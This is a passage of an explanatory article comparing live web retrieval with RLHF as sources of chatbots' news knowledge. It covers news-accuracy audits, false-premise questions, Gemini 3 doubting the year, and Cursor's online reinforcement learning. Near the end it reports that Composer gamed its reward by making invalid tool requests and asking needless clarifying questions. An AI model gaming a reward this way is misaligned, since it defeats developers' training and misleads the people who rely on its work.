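Perplexity, whose main product is AI search, also got the question wrong. Its answer suggested that reports of Maduro's capture probably came from misinformation, which might have made users doubt accurate news they had read. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that the system had flagged the query as "likely fraud" and therefore spent less computation on it. CJR notes that companies don't disclose how their routing works, which makes it hard for users to predict when a query will get less computation.

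The system prompt can affect the decision to search, or at least what the user learns about it. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) quotes the prompts that two companies have published. Anthropic's prompt instructed Claude to admit that its information might be out of date and to direct the user to the web search tool. xAI's prompt told its chatbot Grok: "Your knowledge is continuously updated - no strict knowledge cutoff." Grok's weights do have a cutoff (November 2024 for Grok 4), so the sentence can be true only of Grok together with its search tools.

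### From refusals to answers

Early chatbots with web access often gave no news at all. For the Reuters Institute's *'I'm unable to'*, researchers at the University of Oxford tested ChatGPT and Google's Bard (now Gemini) in January and February 2024. At the time, only business customers had the version of ChatGPT that could search the web. The researchers asked each chatbot three times for the top five headlines from each of 150 news sites in ten countries, making 4,500 headline requests in all.

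ChatGPT produced no news for 54% of the requests, almost always with a message that it could not access the site. The figure for Bard was 95%. Only 8% of requests to ChatGPT returned one of the site's current top five stories. In the seven countries analysed in more detail, another 30% returned real stories from the right site that were older or less prominent, and a few of these were months or years old.

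Some of the refusals happened because publishers had blocked ChatGPT. A site can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers not to access it, and about half of the most widely used news sites were blocking ChatGPT by the end of 2023. ChatGPT gave no news for 86% of requests about sites that blocked it, compared with 20% for other sites.

By the middle of 2025, refusals had almost disappeared. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a much larger test, which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organised with the BBC. In it, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot. The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%.

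Journalists from the broadcasters judged 2,709 answers to a shared set of 30 questions and found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems, such as a missing source or one that didn't support the claim, were the most common (31%), followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and lack of context (14%). Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly with sourcing, while the other three assistants ranged from 30% to 37%.

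Questions about changing events caused the most trouble. The journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. One error closely resembled Rivera and Holm's example. According to the Greek news site Reporter.gr, Copilot gave wrong results for Portugal's parliamentary election because it overlooked the May 2025 vote.

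The 45% covers everything from a false death toll to a missing link, so it isn't the share of false answers. Each question also asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which most users wouldn't do. The judges knew the material well, but they worked for organisations that want AI companies to give them more control over their content and more prominent links. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen to 37%, from 51% in its first test, published in February 2025.

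### The 2026 audit of six chatbots

Suzgun and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, used a stricter measure. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they took articles from six regional BBC News services and had Gemini 3 Flash write 25 five-option multiple-choice questions for each service. A question might ask for a place, a figure or the exact time of an event. They put the 2,100 questions to six models, usually within a day of publication, with each company's web search switched on. They used the companies' developer interfaces, so the results may differ somewhat from those in the consumer apps.

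All six models had cutoffs well before the test. The table also gives results for a smaller set of questions with false premises.

| Model | All six services | US & Canada | Hindi | False premise: correct answer | False premise: noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% | 55% | 80% |
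| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4% | 95.7% | 82.0% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.4% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% | – | – |

On RealTime QA, a weekly test based on news quizzes, the best systems with retrieval scored about 60% in 2022 and in the low 80s by 2024. The two scores aren't directly comparable, but the improvement is too large to attribute to the choice of questions alone.

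To find out how much of this came from searching, Suzgun and colleagues repeated the US and Canadian questions with web search turned off. Accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%. Grok 4's errors rose from 0.8 to 12.2 a day, out of 25 questions. Random guessing would get 20% right, so the models could still work out some answers from what they knew about the people and places involved, but they had to get the news itself from the documents.

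The multiple-choice format makes the models look better than they would in ordinary use. On one day in April, Suzgun and colleagues asked the same questions with and without the options, and accuracy fell from 87% with them to about 70% without. The order of the models stayed the same. The lower score brings the audit closer to the EBU and BBC's results than the headline figures suggest, though the two tests measured different things. BBC reports or other coverage of the same stories are also fairly easy to find, and a small local paper's exclusive would probably be harder. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since, so the ranking is out of date.

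### The gap in Hindi

Every model did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five services. The models wrote fluent Hindi and had little trouble understanding the questions, but their searches often returned English pages on the same subject with different details.

For example, one question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, but English-language shipping sites gave 10–12%, and a model that found one of those sites answered 10%. For Hindi questions, models cited English Wikipedia more than any other site.

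Some of the gap has other causes. BBC Hindi carries more local, transport and education news, and the models answered questions about these topics less accurately in every language. But when Suzgun and colleagues compared questions on the same topic, accuracy was still lowest in Hindi. The researchers also sent all queries from servers in the United States. Search engines adjust results to the user's location, so someone in Delhi might get more Hindi pages and better answers.

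### Questions with a false premise

Users often misremember the news, so Suzgun and colleagues also changed one detail in each of 100 questions about real events. One article reported that the White House had begun or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, and attributed the figure to the Center for Progressive Reform. The altered question asked for the percentage "according to the Heritage Foundation", and its options included 53% and "Insufficient information to answer".

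Accuracy fell sharply in all four models tested. GPT-5 scored 19%, close to the 16.7% expected from random guessing among six options, and it accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary of the audit for general readers, distinguishes detecting a false premise from giving the right answer. Gemini 3 Pro detected 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 detected fewer but answered more questions correctly, which Suzgun and colleagues attribute to its search often finding the true facts anyway.

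When a user's question contains a false detail, the model may go along with it. This has been compared to sycophancy, except that the model accepts the user's version of events instead of the user's opinion. The false detail also ends up in the search query, and the results are likely to match the query, so retrieval can't correct a mistake that determines what the software looks for.

The scores probably overstate the danger in everyday use. Suzgun and colleagues designed the alterations to mislead, and used only English questions from four days. A model that answered "53%" also gave the right figure and failed only to correct the wrong source, which is less serious than inventing a number. Still, if a user asks "By how much did Rivera win yesterday?" when Holm won, the chatbot needs to correct the mistake.

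### Four ways for retrieval to fail

Most of the errors in these studies fall into four groups:

| Failure | What it would look like in the election example |
|---|---|
| No search | The chatbot answers from its weights and names Rivera. |
| Wrong source | The search finds a poll from the spring, or a report on another election. |
| Misreading | The search finds the right report, but the model takes a partial count for the final result. |
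| False citation | The chatbot correctly names Holm but links to a page that doesn't give the result. |

Suzgun and colleagues had three AI judges sort all 1,497 wrong answers from the audit by cause. In 38.8% of cases, the model had found nothing, or nothing relevant enough. This group may include questions for which the model never searched, but the audit has no separate count of them. In another 32.7%, the model had found a relevant source with different details. About 19% involved misreading or faulty inference, and the remaining 9% were badly formatted answers, mostly a problem with the test. The shares are approximate because all three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors.

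Suzgun and colleagues conclude that better search would help more than better reasoning. The evidence supports this, but the language model often writes the query and chooses among the results, so a search can fail because of the model as much as because of the search engine.

A reliable source can still be wrong for the question. When asked for the average audience of the television series *Dawson's Creek*, Grok 4 calculated 4.95 million from Wikipedia's figures for each season and answered five million. This counted as an error because the BBC article gave a figure of about six million, although Grok's calculation may well be the better estimate. In a more serious case from the EBU and BBC's study, Gemini was asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. It used material from a satirical programme on Radio France and presented the jokes as fact.

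Sometimes the system can't use the best source because the publisher has blocked it. The BBC asks AI companies not to collect its articles without permission, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never cited the BBC in the audit, while Grok 4 cited it in 28.5% of its answers. Claude still answered 90.4% of the questions correctly, so other sites must have carried most of the same facts.

Misreading was less common because models usually gave the right answer once they had the right source. One exception was when Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked up the per-episode budget of the Canadian series *Heated Rivalry*. It found two reports of less than C$5 million and one of about "$3.6 million", and chose C$3.6 million. The BBC article gave both figures as the same amount in two currencies. Models also sometimes replaced the evidence with their own reasoning, which accounted for 21% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors and 6% to 10%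 of the other models'. Asked when a man had learned that his wife was safe after a school shooting, Gemini estimated the time from the length of the lockdown and was more than an hour too early.

False citations can accompany correct answers as well as wrong ones. In its answer about Musk, Gemini named Radio France as its source, but the link led to a video from the British newspaper *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information. Across all six models in the audit, there was no clear relation between how often a model cited a page and how accurate it was. GPT-5 cited at least one page in 97.8% of its answers and got 85.0% of the questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro cited a page in only 84.7% and got 93.7% right.

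A link lets the user check an answer against its source, which isn't possible when the answer comes from the weights alone, but few people follow the links. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, which The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* summarises, 10% of respondents used chatbots for news every week. Only 4% said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines.

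## How feedback training and retrieval differ

RLHF and retrieval can both change a chatbot's answer to the same question, but they do it at different times and by different means. This table compares RLHF with live search in a typical chatbot:

| | RLHF | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The model's weights | The text in the model's context |
| When | During post-training, before the user asks | After the user asks |
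| How long the change lasts | Until the developer trains or replaces the model | As long as the text stays in that conversation's context |
| What people contribute | Judgements about which answer is better | Documents, usually written for other readers |
| Can the product show a source? | No | Yes, by linking to the retrieved page |
| How to correct an error | Collect new comparisons and train again, or restore older weights | Correct the document, or find a better one |
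| What an update costs | Ratings, computing and new tests of the whole model | Little for each new document, but every search adds a cost |
| Typical failures | Flattery, overconfidence, needless hedging or refusal | No search, wrong source, misreading, false citation |

A rater's judgement in March can influence a chatbot's answers for a year, even if the developer no longer employs any raters. But if the search service fails, the chatbot immediately goes back to answering from its weights.

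*To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026), a study of how retrieval and pretraining interact, notes that knowledge in the weights is expensive to update and hard to trace to a source. Habits learned through RLHF are just as hard to trace. OpenAI's researchers suspected that raters had rewarded hedging, but they couldn't point to the comparison that made InstructGPT hedge in its answer about a pumpkin. Retrieval software keeps a record of the passages it adds to the context, but the record doesn't show which ones the model relied on.

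The two methods also differ in how errors get corrected. If a newspaper names the wrong winner and corrects its report an hour later, the next search may find the correction even if no one at the AI company noticed the mistake. An error in the weights stays until the developer finds it, trains new weights and checks that nothing else got worse. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI needed about a day just to restore weights it already had.

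Training can cost less than search. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a survey, describes LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains added ones, which are 100 to 1,000 times fewer. With a variant of LoRA, developers can fine-tune a model with 65 billion weights on a single graphics card. If an update cost $50,000 and a search cost one cent (both numbers are invented), search would become more expensive after five million questions. Training is therefore a good value for politeness, which matters in every answer, but an update with election results would be out of date long before it paid for itself.

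The same survey notes that retrieval moves the reliability problem from the model to the retriever, because a model that receives the wrong passage will repeat it. A model may also disregard a correct passage. *FineTuneBench* (2024), a test of commercial fine-tuning services, cites research in which models did not reliably follow the text they received, especially when it conflicted with what they had learned in pretraining.

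### The election question in four systems

Take the pretrained model from the earlier example, which gives "Rivera" a probability of 0.6 and "Holm" 0.3, and a copy of it that has gone through RLHF. Both get the question "Who won yesterday's election?", once without search and once with the election-night report in the context. One would expect roughly these answers:

| | Without search | With the report |
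|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | "Rivera won", or a list of further questions | "Holm won", perhaps followed by an invented new question |
| After RLHF | "I can't know the result yet", or a confident "Rivera won" | "Holm won", as a direct answer with a link |

Without search, the pretrained model will probably name Rivera if the prompt ends with "Answer:", because that makes a name the likely continuation.

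Without search, the RLHF-trained model has no better information, but it may handle the lack of it differently. Suppose raters preferred admissions of ignorance about recent events, giving an admission a reward of 2 and either name a reward of 0. With β at 0.5, the formula for the best policy raises the probability of an admission from 10% to 86% and leaves Rivera with 9% and Holm with 5%. If the raters had preferred confident answers, the model would name Rivera more often than before, but it would not learn from either preference that Holm won.

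With the report in the context, "Holm" becomes the likely continuation for both models, because text that follows a report is usually consistent with it. The pretrained model can't be relied on to request a search, so the software has to search for every question. The model may also keep writing after the name, since it wasn't trained to stop after answering. The RLHF-trained model is more likely to answer only the question, and to mention that the count isn't final if the report includes that information.

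Some systems have used only one of these methods. Lewis and colleagues' 2020 system retrieved documents but was not trained on human preferences, while InstructGPT was trained with RLHF but did not use retrieval.

Still, post-training may affect how well a model uses documents. In *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy*, Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) gave retrieved Wikipedia passages to the pretrained and post-trained versions of four small open models, and the pretrained versions mostly did better. Llama 2 7B averaged 28% on Natural Questions and 60% on the trivia test TriviaQA, while its chat version averaged 19% and 42%. In one case, the passages said that Burgess Meredith played the Penguin in the *Batman* television series and Danny DeVito played him in a film. When asked about the series, the pretrained model answered "Burgess Meredith" and the chat model answered "Danny DeVito".

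The scoring probably exaggerates this difference. An answer counted as correct only if it contained the expected words, and the researchers cut off answers on Natural Questions after 15 tokens. With the chat model's usual prompt format, its average on Natural Questions fell to about 1%, compared with 21% on TriviaQA, where it had up to 50 tokens. Its answer about the Penguin began "Based on the provided documents, the answer is", an opening that would use up most of a 15-token limit. The chat versions had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

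### Fine-tuning against retrieval as a source of facts

Some researchers have compared training a model on new facts with retrieving them. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, wrote 910 multiple-choice questions with GPT-4's help about events in the United States from August to November 2023, after the models' cutoffs. They either let a model retrieve passages from Wikipedia articles about the events or continued its pretraining on those articles. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, used more than 10,000 questions about events of 2024, designed to require combining several facts. They also tried supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers.

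Every question had four options, so guessing would get 25% right.

| Study | Model | Nothing added | Retrieval | Continued pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovadia and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 87.5% | 50.4% | – |
| Ovadia and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 58.5% | 21.9% | – |
| Ovadia and colleagues | Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 87.6% | 51.1% | – |
| Yang, Song and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 27.6% | 65.4% | 32.0% | 81.3% |
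| Yang, Song and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 27.8% | 67.2% | 32.9% | 83.2% |
| Yang, Song and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 32.6% | 75.3% | 39.2% | 88.4% |

In the 2023 study, continued pretraining taught the models little and made Llama 2 worse. When Ovadia and colleagues added ten paraphrases of each passage to the training text, the three models scored 58.8%, 39.2% and 56.6%. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of paraphrases, and the researchers suggest that a model has to see a new fact in many wordings to learn it. Combining training with retrieval worked less well than retrieval alone. The test favoured retrieval, though, because each question came from a passage that the retriever could find.

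Supervised fine-tuning beat retrieval by 13 to 16 points in the 2026 study, but the fine-tuned models had practised on questions about the same events they were tested on. Yang, Song and colleagues had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 each write two questions about every passage, then trained on DeepSeek's questions and tested on GPT-4's. The models had probably also learned to handle this kind of question, since fine-tuning on science questions raised accuracy on held-out ones from roughly 35–45% to about 80–87%. To get the same benefit for yesterday's election, somebody would have to write questions about the result and train the model on them before the first user asked.

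*Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) cites one study in which fine-tuning on questions about recent news taught models little, and others in which fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs helped considerably. In one of the latter, combining fine-tuning with retrieval worked even better, contrary to what Ovadia and colleagues found. How researchers prepare the training data seems to matter a great deal.

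None of these studies trained a model on human comparisons to see whether it learned new facts. Ovadia and colleagues say that RLHF and direct preference optimisation (DPO) focus on the quality and behaviour of answers, not necessarily on breadth of knowledge, and they leave methods based on reinforcement learning to future work. The case against RLHF as a source of news is therefore indirect. Continued pretraining shows a model the whole fact, which a comparison often doesn't, yet the models still learned little without paraphrases.

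The last two rows of the table give measurements for a comparison much like the four-system example. Retrieval added 39 points to the pretrained Llama 2's score and 43 to the instruction-tuned version's. Instruction tuning added 5 points without documents and 8 with them. Unlike in Cuconasu and colleagues' test, the post-trained model used documents better than the pretrained one. This may be because the researchers in this test compared the probabilities of the option letters, so a wordy opening couldn't lower the model's score.

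### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

A day before Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, the model rejected true information that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had put in its context, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's pretraining data ended in 2024.

Karpathy's account appears in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a review of the model. When he told Gemini it was 2025, the model accused him of trying to trick it. He supplied articles, images and Wikipedia entries, and it replied that they were fakes made with generative AI and listed the supposed "dead giveaways". He later noticed he had forgotten to turn on the Google Search tool. With the tool on, the model searched the web and accepted the date.

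Retrieval usually helps by bringing in text that the model lacks, but here the evidence was already in the context before the first search. A model can reject a true text it already has, and Bayes' rule can illustrate how. Suppose the probability that it is really 2025 starts at 5%. A user could fake an article as a trick, so the article might be only 1.1 times as likely to appear if the date is real as if it isn't. Seeing it would raise the probability to just 5.5%. Search results are much harder for a user to fake. If they are 200 times as likely under the real date, they would raise the probability from 5% to 91%. The numbers are invented, and a language model needn't work this way, but the example shows why a text's origin can matter as much as its content.

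Karpathy's test wasn't a controlled experiment, because turning on the tool brought in new pages, changed where the evidence came from, and may also have changed the system prompt. He thought he might have had an earlier version of the model with an outdated system prompt. An outdated prompt can't explain every such case, because Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, found the same disbelief when the system prompt gave the correct date. In its reasoning, the model treated her articles about recent events as fiction, although its editing suggestions showed no sign of this.

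The episode also doesn't show that search reliably fixes the problem. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) describes the model three months later, with search on. Asked who led the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but in the visible part of its reasoning it had said the news results resembled "alternate reality or satire". The post reports that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer eventually.

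The episode also doesn't show why the model was so suspicious. Blair guesses that Google used too much reinforcement learning on test-like tasks, so the model came to treat ordinary requests as tests. If so, post-training would have made retrieval less effective, but the chat transcripts can't confirm this. Karpathy's search didn't teach the model what year it was, because the weights stayed the same. The argument could have started again in a new conversation with neither the search tool nor the correct date.

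### Three checks an outsider can make

Most users can't inspect a chatbot's weights or its full context, but they can test where a piece of news came from. The best test question is about an event after the model's cutoff and has an answer that is hard to guess, such as Holm's exact share of the vote.

If a chatbot gives the right figure with search on but not with it off, the figure almost certainly came from retrieval. If a product has no search switch, a user can sometimes compare two products that use the same model. In a Google forum thread, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), one user reported that the model gave the correct date in the Gemini web app but the wrong year in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. Another user attributed the difference to the web app's tools.

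A correct answer with search off doesn't prove that the model learned the fact in training, because the system prompt may contain it. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reproduces a prompt that lists the company's newest models, so Claude can name them without a search. Turning on search can also change the system prompt. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, chats with web search use other versions, which the company doesn't publish.

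If both answers are wrong, the chatbot may not have searched. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with more than 600 questions about the US midterm elections, with web search available. Claude Opus 4.7 searched for 92% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. No setting turns off RLHF. Developers of open models often publish the pretrained version too, but comparing it with the finished model shows the combined effect of all post-training, not just RLHF.

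When a user asks a model for its source, a working link to a page that appeared after the training cutoff and contains the exact figure is good evidence of retrieval. The user has to open the link, because a model can generate a web address without looking anything up. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity says the model added reference links to a website, none of which worked. The Gemini web app then supplied current links. The user suspected that the two had been trained differently, but a search tool in the web app would also explain the difference.

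Real links don't guarantee a true answer either. In January 2026, Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, gave 2028 as the year after 2026. Futurism's *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* (2026) notes that the summary listed several sources for this. Even when a linked page supports the answer, readers can't tell from the link whether the model took the fact from that page or already had it in its weights, particularly if the event happened before the training cutoff. A missing link doesn't prove that the answer came from the weights, since some products retrieve pages without citing them.

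With search and any memory features off, the user can tell the chatbot that Holm won, confirm that it repeats this, then open a new chat and ask again. If it no longer names Holm, the information was only in the first conversation's context. Claude, for example, has separate settings for searching past chats and for generating memories from them, and either could carry Holm's name into the new chat.

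One repetition isn't enough, because the software draws tokens at random. A model that answers "Holm won" with a probability of 0.27 will do so at least once in five new chats 79% of the time, even if it has no information about the result. An identical answer in every chat is also hard to interpret, because it could come from pretraining, RLHF or a system prompt that the company adds to each chat.

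## Why live news access is sometimes called RLHF

When a chatbot correctly names the winner of yesterday's game, people may credit RLHF even though the answer came from a search. Nobody knows how often people make this mistake. Four web searches and one search of PubMed, a database of medical literature, found no page that calls live news access RLHF, so they provide no evidence that the mistake is common. People may make it mainly in conversation, which leaves no public record.

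### The closest published case

*What is RLHF?*, an explainer from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, comes close to describing retrieval as part of RLHF. Its example is a chatbot that answers employees' questions about their company. Its section on supervised fine-tuning says that developers can fine-tune the model to the company's knowledge base "by using techniques such as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)".

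Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) isn't a fine-tuning technique, because it doesn't change the model's weights. One of AWS's sample questions is where the HR department is in Boston. If the department moves, a RAG system can give the new location as soon as somebody updates the document, whereas the developer would have to retrain a fine-tuned model.

A developer can combine retrieval and fine-tuning, as Lewis and colleagues did when they trained BART with retrieved passages in its input. AWS, however, describes RAG as the means of fine-tuning.

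The explainer also doesn't clearly separate training from answering. It says the model uses the reward model to refine its policy "before responding to prompts", by evaluating several responses and choosing the one with the highest expected reward. If this selection happens when a user asks a question, it is best-of-N sampling, not RLHF.

Someone who read only this AWS page could conclude that RLHF includes fetching documents and happens while the user waits. Its weather example might add to the confusion. AWS gives two replies to a question about the weather, both with a temperature of 30 degrees, to show that people may prefer the more natural wording. RLHF can teach a model that wording, but the temperature has to come from a weather service. AWS doesn't claim otherwise, and it doesn't mention news.

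### Words that suggest continued learning

Several habits of speech could lead people to confuse RLHF with live news access. The wording in each case below is documented, but its link to this confusion is an inference.

In everyday use, "feedback" and "learning" usually describe something that goes on indefinitely. IBM's *What is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)?* says that an AI agent "learns from experience, much like humans do". It also calls the policy "continuously updated", but adds that this happens during training. A reader who misses that qualification could easily think a chatbot learns from each day's events.

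Textbook definitions of reinforcement learning carry a similar risk. *Application of artificial intelligence chatbots, including ChatGPT, in education, scholarly work, programming*, a 2023 review of ChatGPT's uses, contrasts learning from fixed data with reinforcement learning, in which an agent interacts with an uncertain, changing environment. That is a fair description of reinforcement learning in general, but in RLHF for a language model, the "environment" is a set of prompts and a reward model, and neither contains current news unless someone adds it.

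Riemer and Peter write that many people they talk to are surprised to hear how little chatbots learn from use. They add that AI systems often confidently describe themselves as learning systems, and that many reports and even academic papers repeat the claim. A chatbot generates its account of itself token by token, the same way it generates its other answers. So if a user asks how it knew about Holm's victory, it may give a plausible story about training when it actually found the result through a search.

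### Three things "real-time" can mean

"Real-time" can refer to current information, a fast reply, or training that follows soon after use. The social network X, where users can ask Grok questions, uses it to mean current information. Its help page says Grok can decide to run a "real-time web search" and has access to real-time public posts.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, also uses "real-time" to describe training. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions and can release a new version as often as every five hours. This training needn't teach Composer anything about the news, because the reward depends on how programmers respond to its work. The article also reports a 10.3% drop in latency, the delay before a reply, and advertisers might call that faster response "real-time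 performance" too.

The word "real-time" also appears in descriptions of RLHF. The online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with Liu and colleagues' survey, reproduces a sample definition in which evaluators give feedback "in real-time (or close to real-time)", meaning that they judge an agent's actions soon after it takes them. A reader who has just seen the word used for search might think it means feedback on today's events.

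### One product that searches posts and trains on them

Grok can use the same post on X in more than one way. Suppose a user posts "Holm has won" on election night. According to X's help page:

- Grok may find the post in a search and use it to answer somebody's question.
- X may share the post with xAI, Grok's developer, which may use it to train or fine-tune its models.
- X may also share a user's posts, interests and past conversations with xAI to personalise that user's answers.

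A search can put the post into Grok's context the same evening, while training on the post can affect only the weights of a later version. Users may understandably confuse the two, since either could lead Grok to name Holm. Neither is RLHF, because nobody has judged an answer.

X describes search and training separately and clearly, but one sentence about its training opt-out is confusing. For features that Grok powers, such as X's recommendations, X says the opt-out doesn't prevent "a deployed model from learning as a result of its normal use". X doesn't explain whether this learning changes Grok's weights or only the information stored about a user.

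### RLHF and current events in an early article

Writers have discussed RLHF alongside up-to-date language models since ChatGPT appeared. Researcher Nathan Lambert's Interconnects article *RLHF, 'online' ML systems, and RL going mainstream* (2022) covers both as examples of models that developers update repeatedly. In his account of RLHF, people who are often not the product's end users are paid to comment on a model's strengths and weaknesses. A few paragraphs later, he describes the "online language model", a project with Hugging Face to build a model that stays up to date with current events.

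Lambert distinguishes the two and says the online language model doesn't use the kinds of feedback he has described. Much of the work on that model went into finding out how old the training texts were, for instance from dates at the top of news articles, because common collections didn't record this. But he also assumes that later systems of this kind will have "real-time feedback". A hurried reader could conclude that human feedback keeps a model current, although there is no evidence that the article led anyone to think so.

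The same article discusses Monolith, a recommendation system from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Monolith keeps training on users' actions after its release and regularly copies the new weights into the running service. So some familiar products do learn all day, and people may assume that a chatbot does too.

### What the public believes

Surveys show that many people misunderstand how chatbots work, but not that they confuse retrieval with RLHF. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what an AI system does when someone asks it a question. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed the published data:

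| What the system does | All adults |
|---|---|
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guesses which words should come next, based on patterns it learned | 28% |
| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passes the question to a person who writes the answer | 6% |

Experience with chatbots made almost no difference. Among regular users, 44% chose the database and 27% the guessing of words.

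The survey counts the database answer as wrong, and for a language model on its own, it is. The answer is partly right for a chatbot with live search, because the software looks up information before the model generates a response. None of the options described this kind of search, so some of the 45% may have been thinking of a product that uses it.

Another question asked how AI systems learn to write. Only 39% chose reading huge amounts of text, while 33% thought that programmers had written rules and 23% that people had typed in answers to millions of questions. The last group was wrong about pretraining, but supervised fine-tuning does use a far smaller number of answers that people wrote.

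*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) used focus groups to study how people without technical training form theories about chatbots. Participants interpreted terms such as "machine learning", drew conclusions from their own use, and compared chatbots with familiar objects. This makes it more plausible that a phrase like "human feedback" could shape what people believe about news answers. But focus groups can't show how many people hold a belief, and the findings are about chatbots in general.

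### Cases that test the distinction

Some products do change in response to their users or the news, and those changes are harder to name.

| Case | What changes | Does the name RLHF fit? |
|---|---|---|
| A memory feature | Stored notes, and through them the context of later chats | No |
| A thumbs-up button | A record of the rating, and the weights only if the developer trains on it | It depends on the training |
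| Repeated pretraining on news | The weights | No |
| Reinforcement learning from accepted and rejected suggestions | The weights, every few hours | Literally yes, but not in the strict sense |
| Reinforcement learning from users' replies, scored by a judge model | The weights, while people use the product | Only loosely |

A memory feature works much like retrieval from notes about one person. If Ana tells her chatbot that Holm won, the software may save a note and add it to the context when she asks about the election a week later. The chatbot then answers "Holm" for Ana but may still answer "Rivera" for everyone else.

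Pressing a thumbs-up button doesn't immediately change the model's weights either. A developer may train on the ratings later, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4o update. This is RLHF if the developer fits a reward model to the ratings and uses it for reinforcement learning, even though the ratings concern single answers instead of pairs. Only counting the ratings to compare two versions of a product isn't training. In either case, a thumbs-up for "Holm won" can't put the result into other users' contexts.

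Repeated pretraining on news teaches a model new facts because the text states them. Nobody judges the model's answers, so the name RLHF doesn't fit. It also isn't retrieval, since the model receives no documents when it answers. The first version of the online language model relied on training a new model every couple of months. At two-month intervals, the next model would arrive a month after an event on average, even if training took no time.

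#### Learning from a keystroke

Cursor's Tab model suggests the next change to a programmer's code, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025) explain how such choices can serve as a reward. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the probability that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

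0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best when it shows a suggestion only if p is above 25%. Showing one gains an average of 0.15 when p is 40% and loses 0.15 when p is 10%. Cursor releases a new version to users, collects their choices and trains again, in a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate.

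This is reinforcement learning, and the feedback comes from humans, so the literal name fits better than it does for direct preference optimisation (DPO). The strict definition requires a reward model fitted to human judgements, but here the reward comes directly from the keystroke. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment*, the documentation for a similar system, lists the lack of a separate reward model as an advantage. Its software counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't accept it within 10 seconds, even if the user was interrupted.

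Composer gets richer signals, including whether users keep its edits. In a comparison between versions of Composer 1.5, the rate at which edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Fast training also lets a model exploit mistakes in the reward quickly. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as one for reading a file. Composer then learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid requests on tasks it would probably fail. At another point it asked more and more clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected the reward in both cases.

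However often Cursor repeats this cycle, the keystrokes only show which code people want. A coding model could pick up recent habits this way, such as a preference for a new library, but it wouldn't learn who won an election from accepted suggestions.

#### Learning from what the user says next

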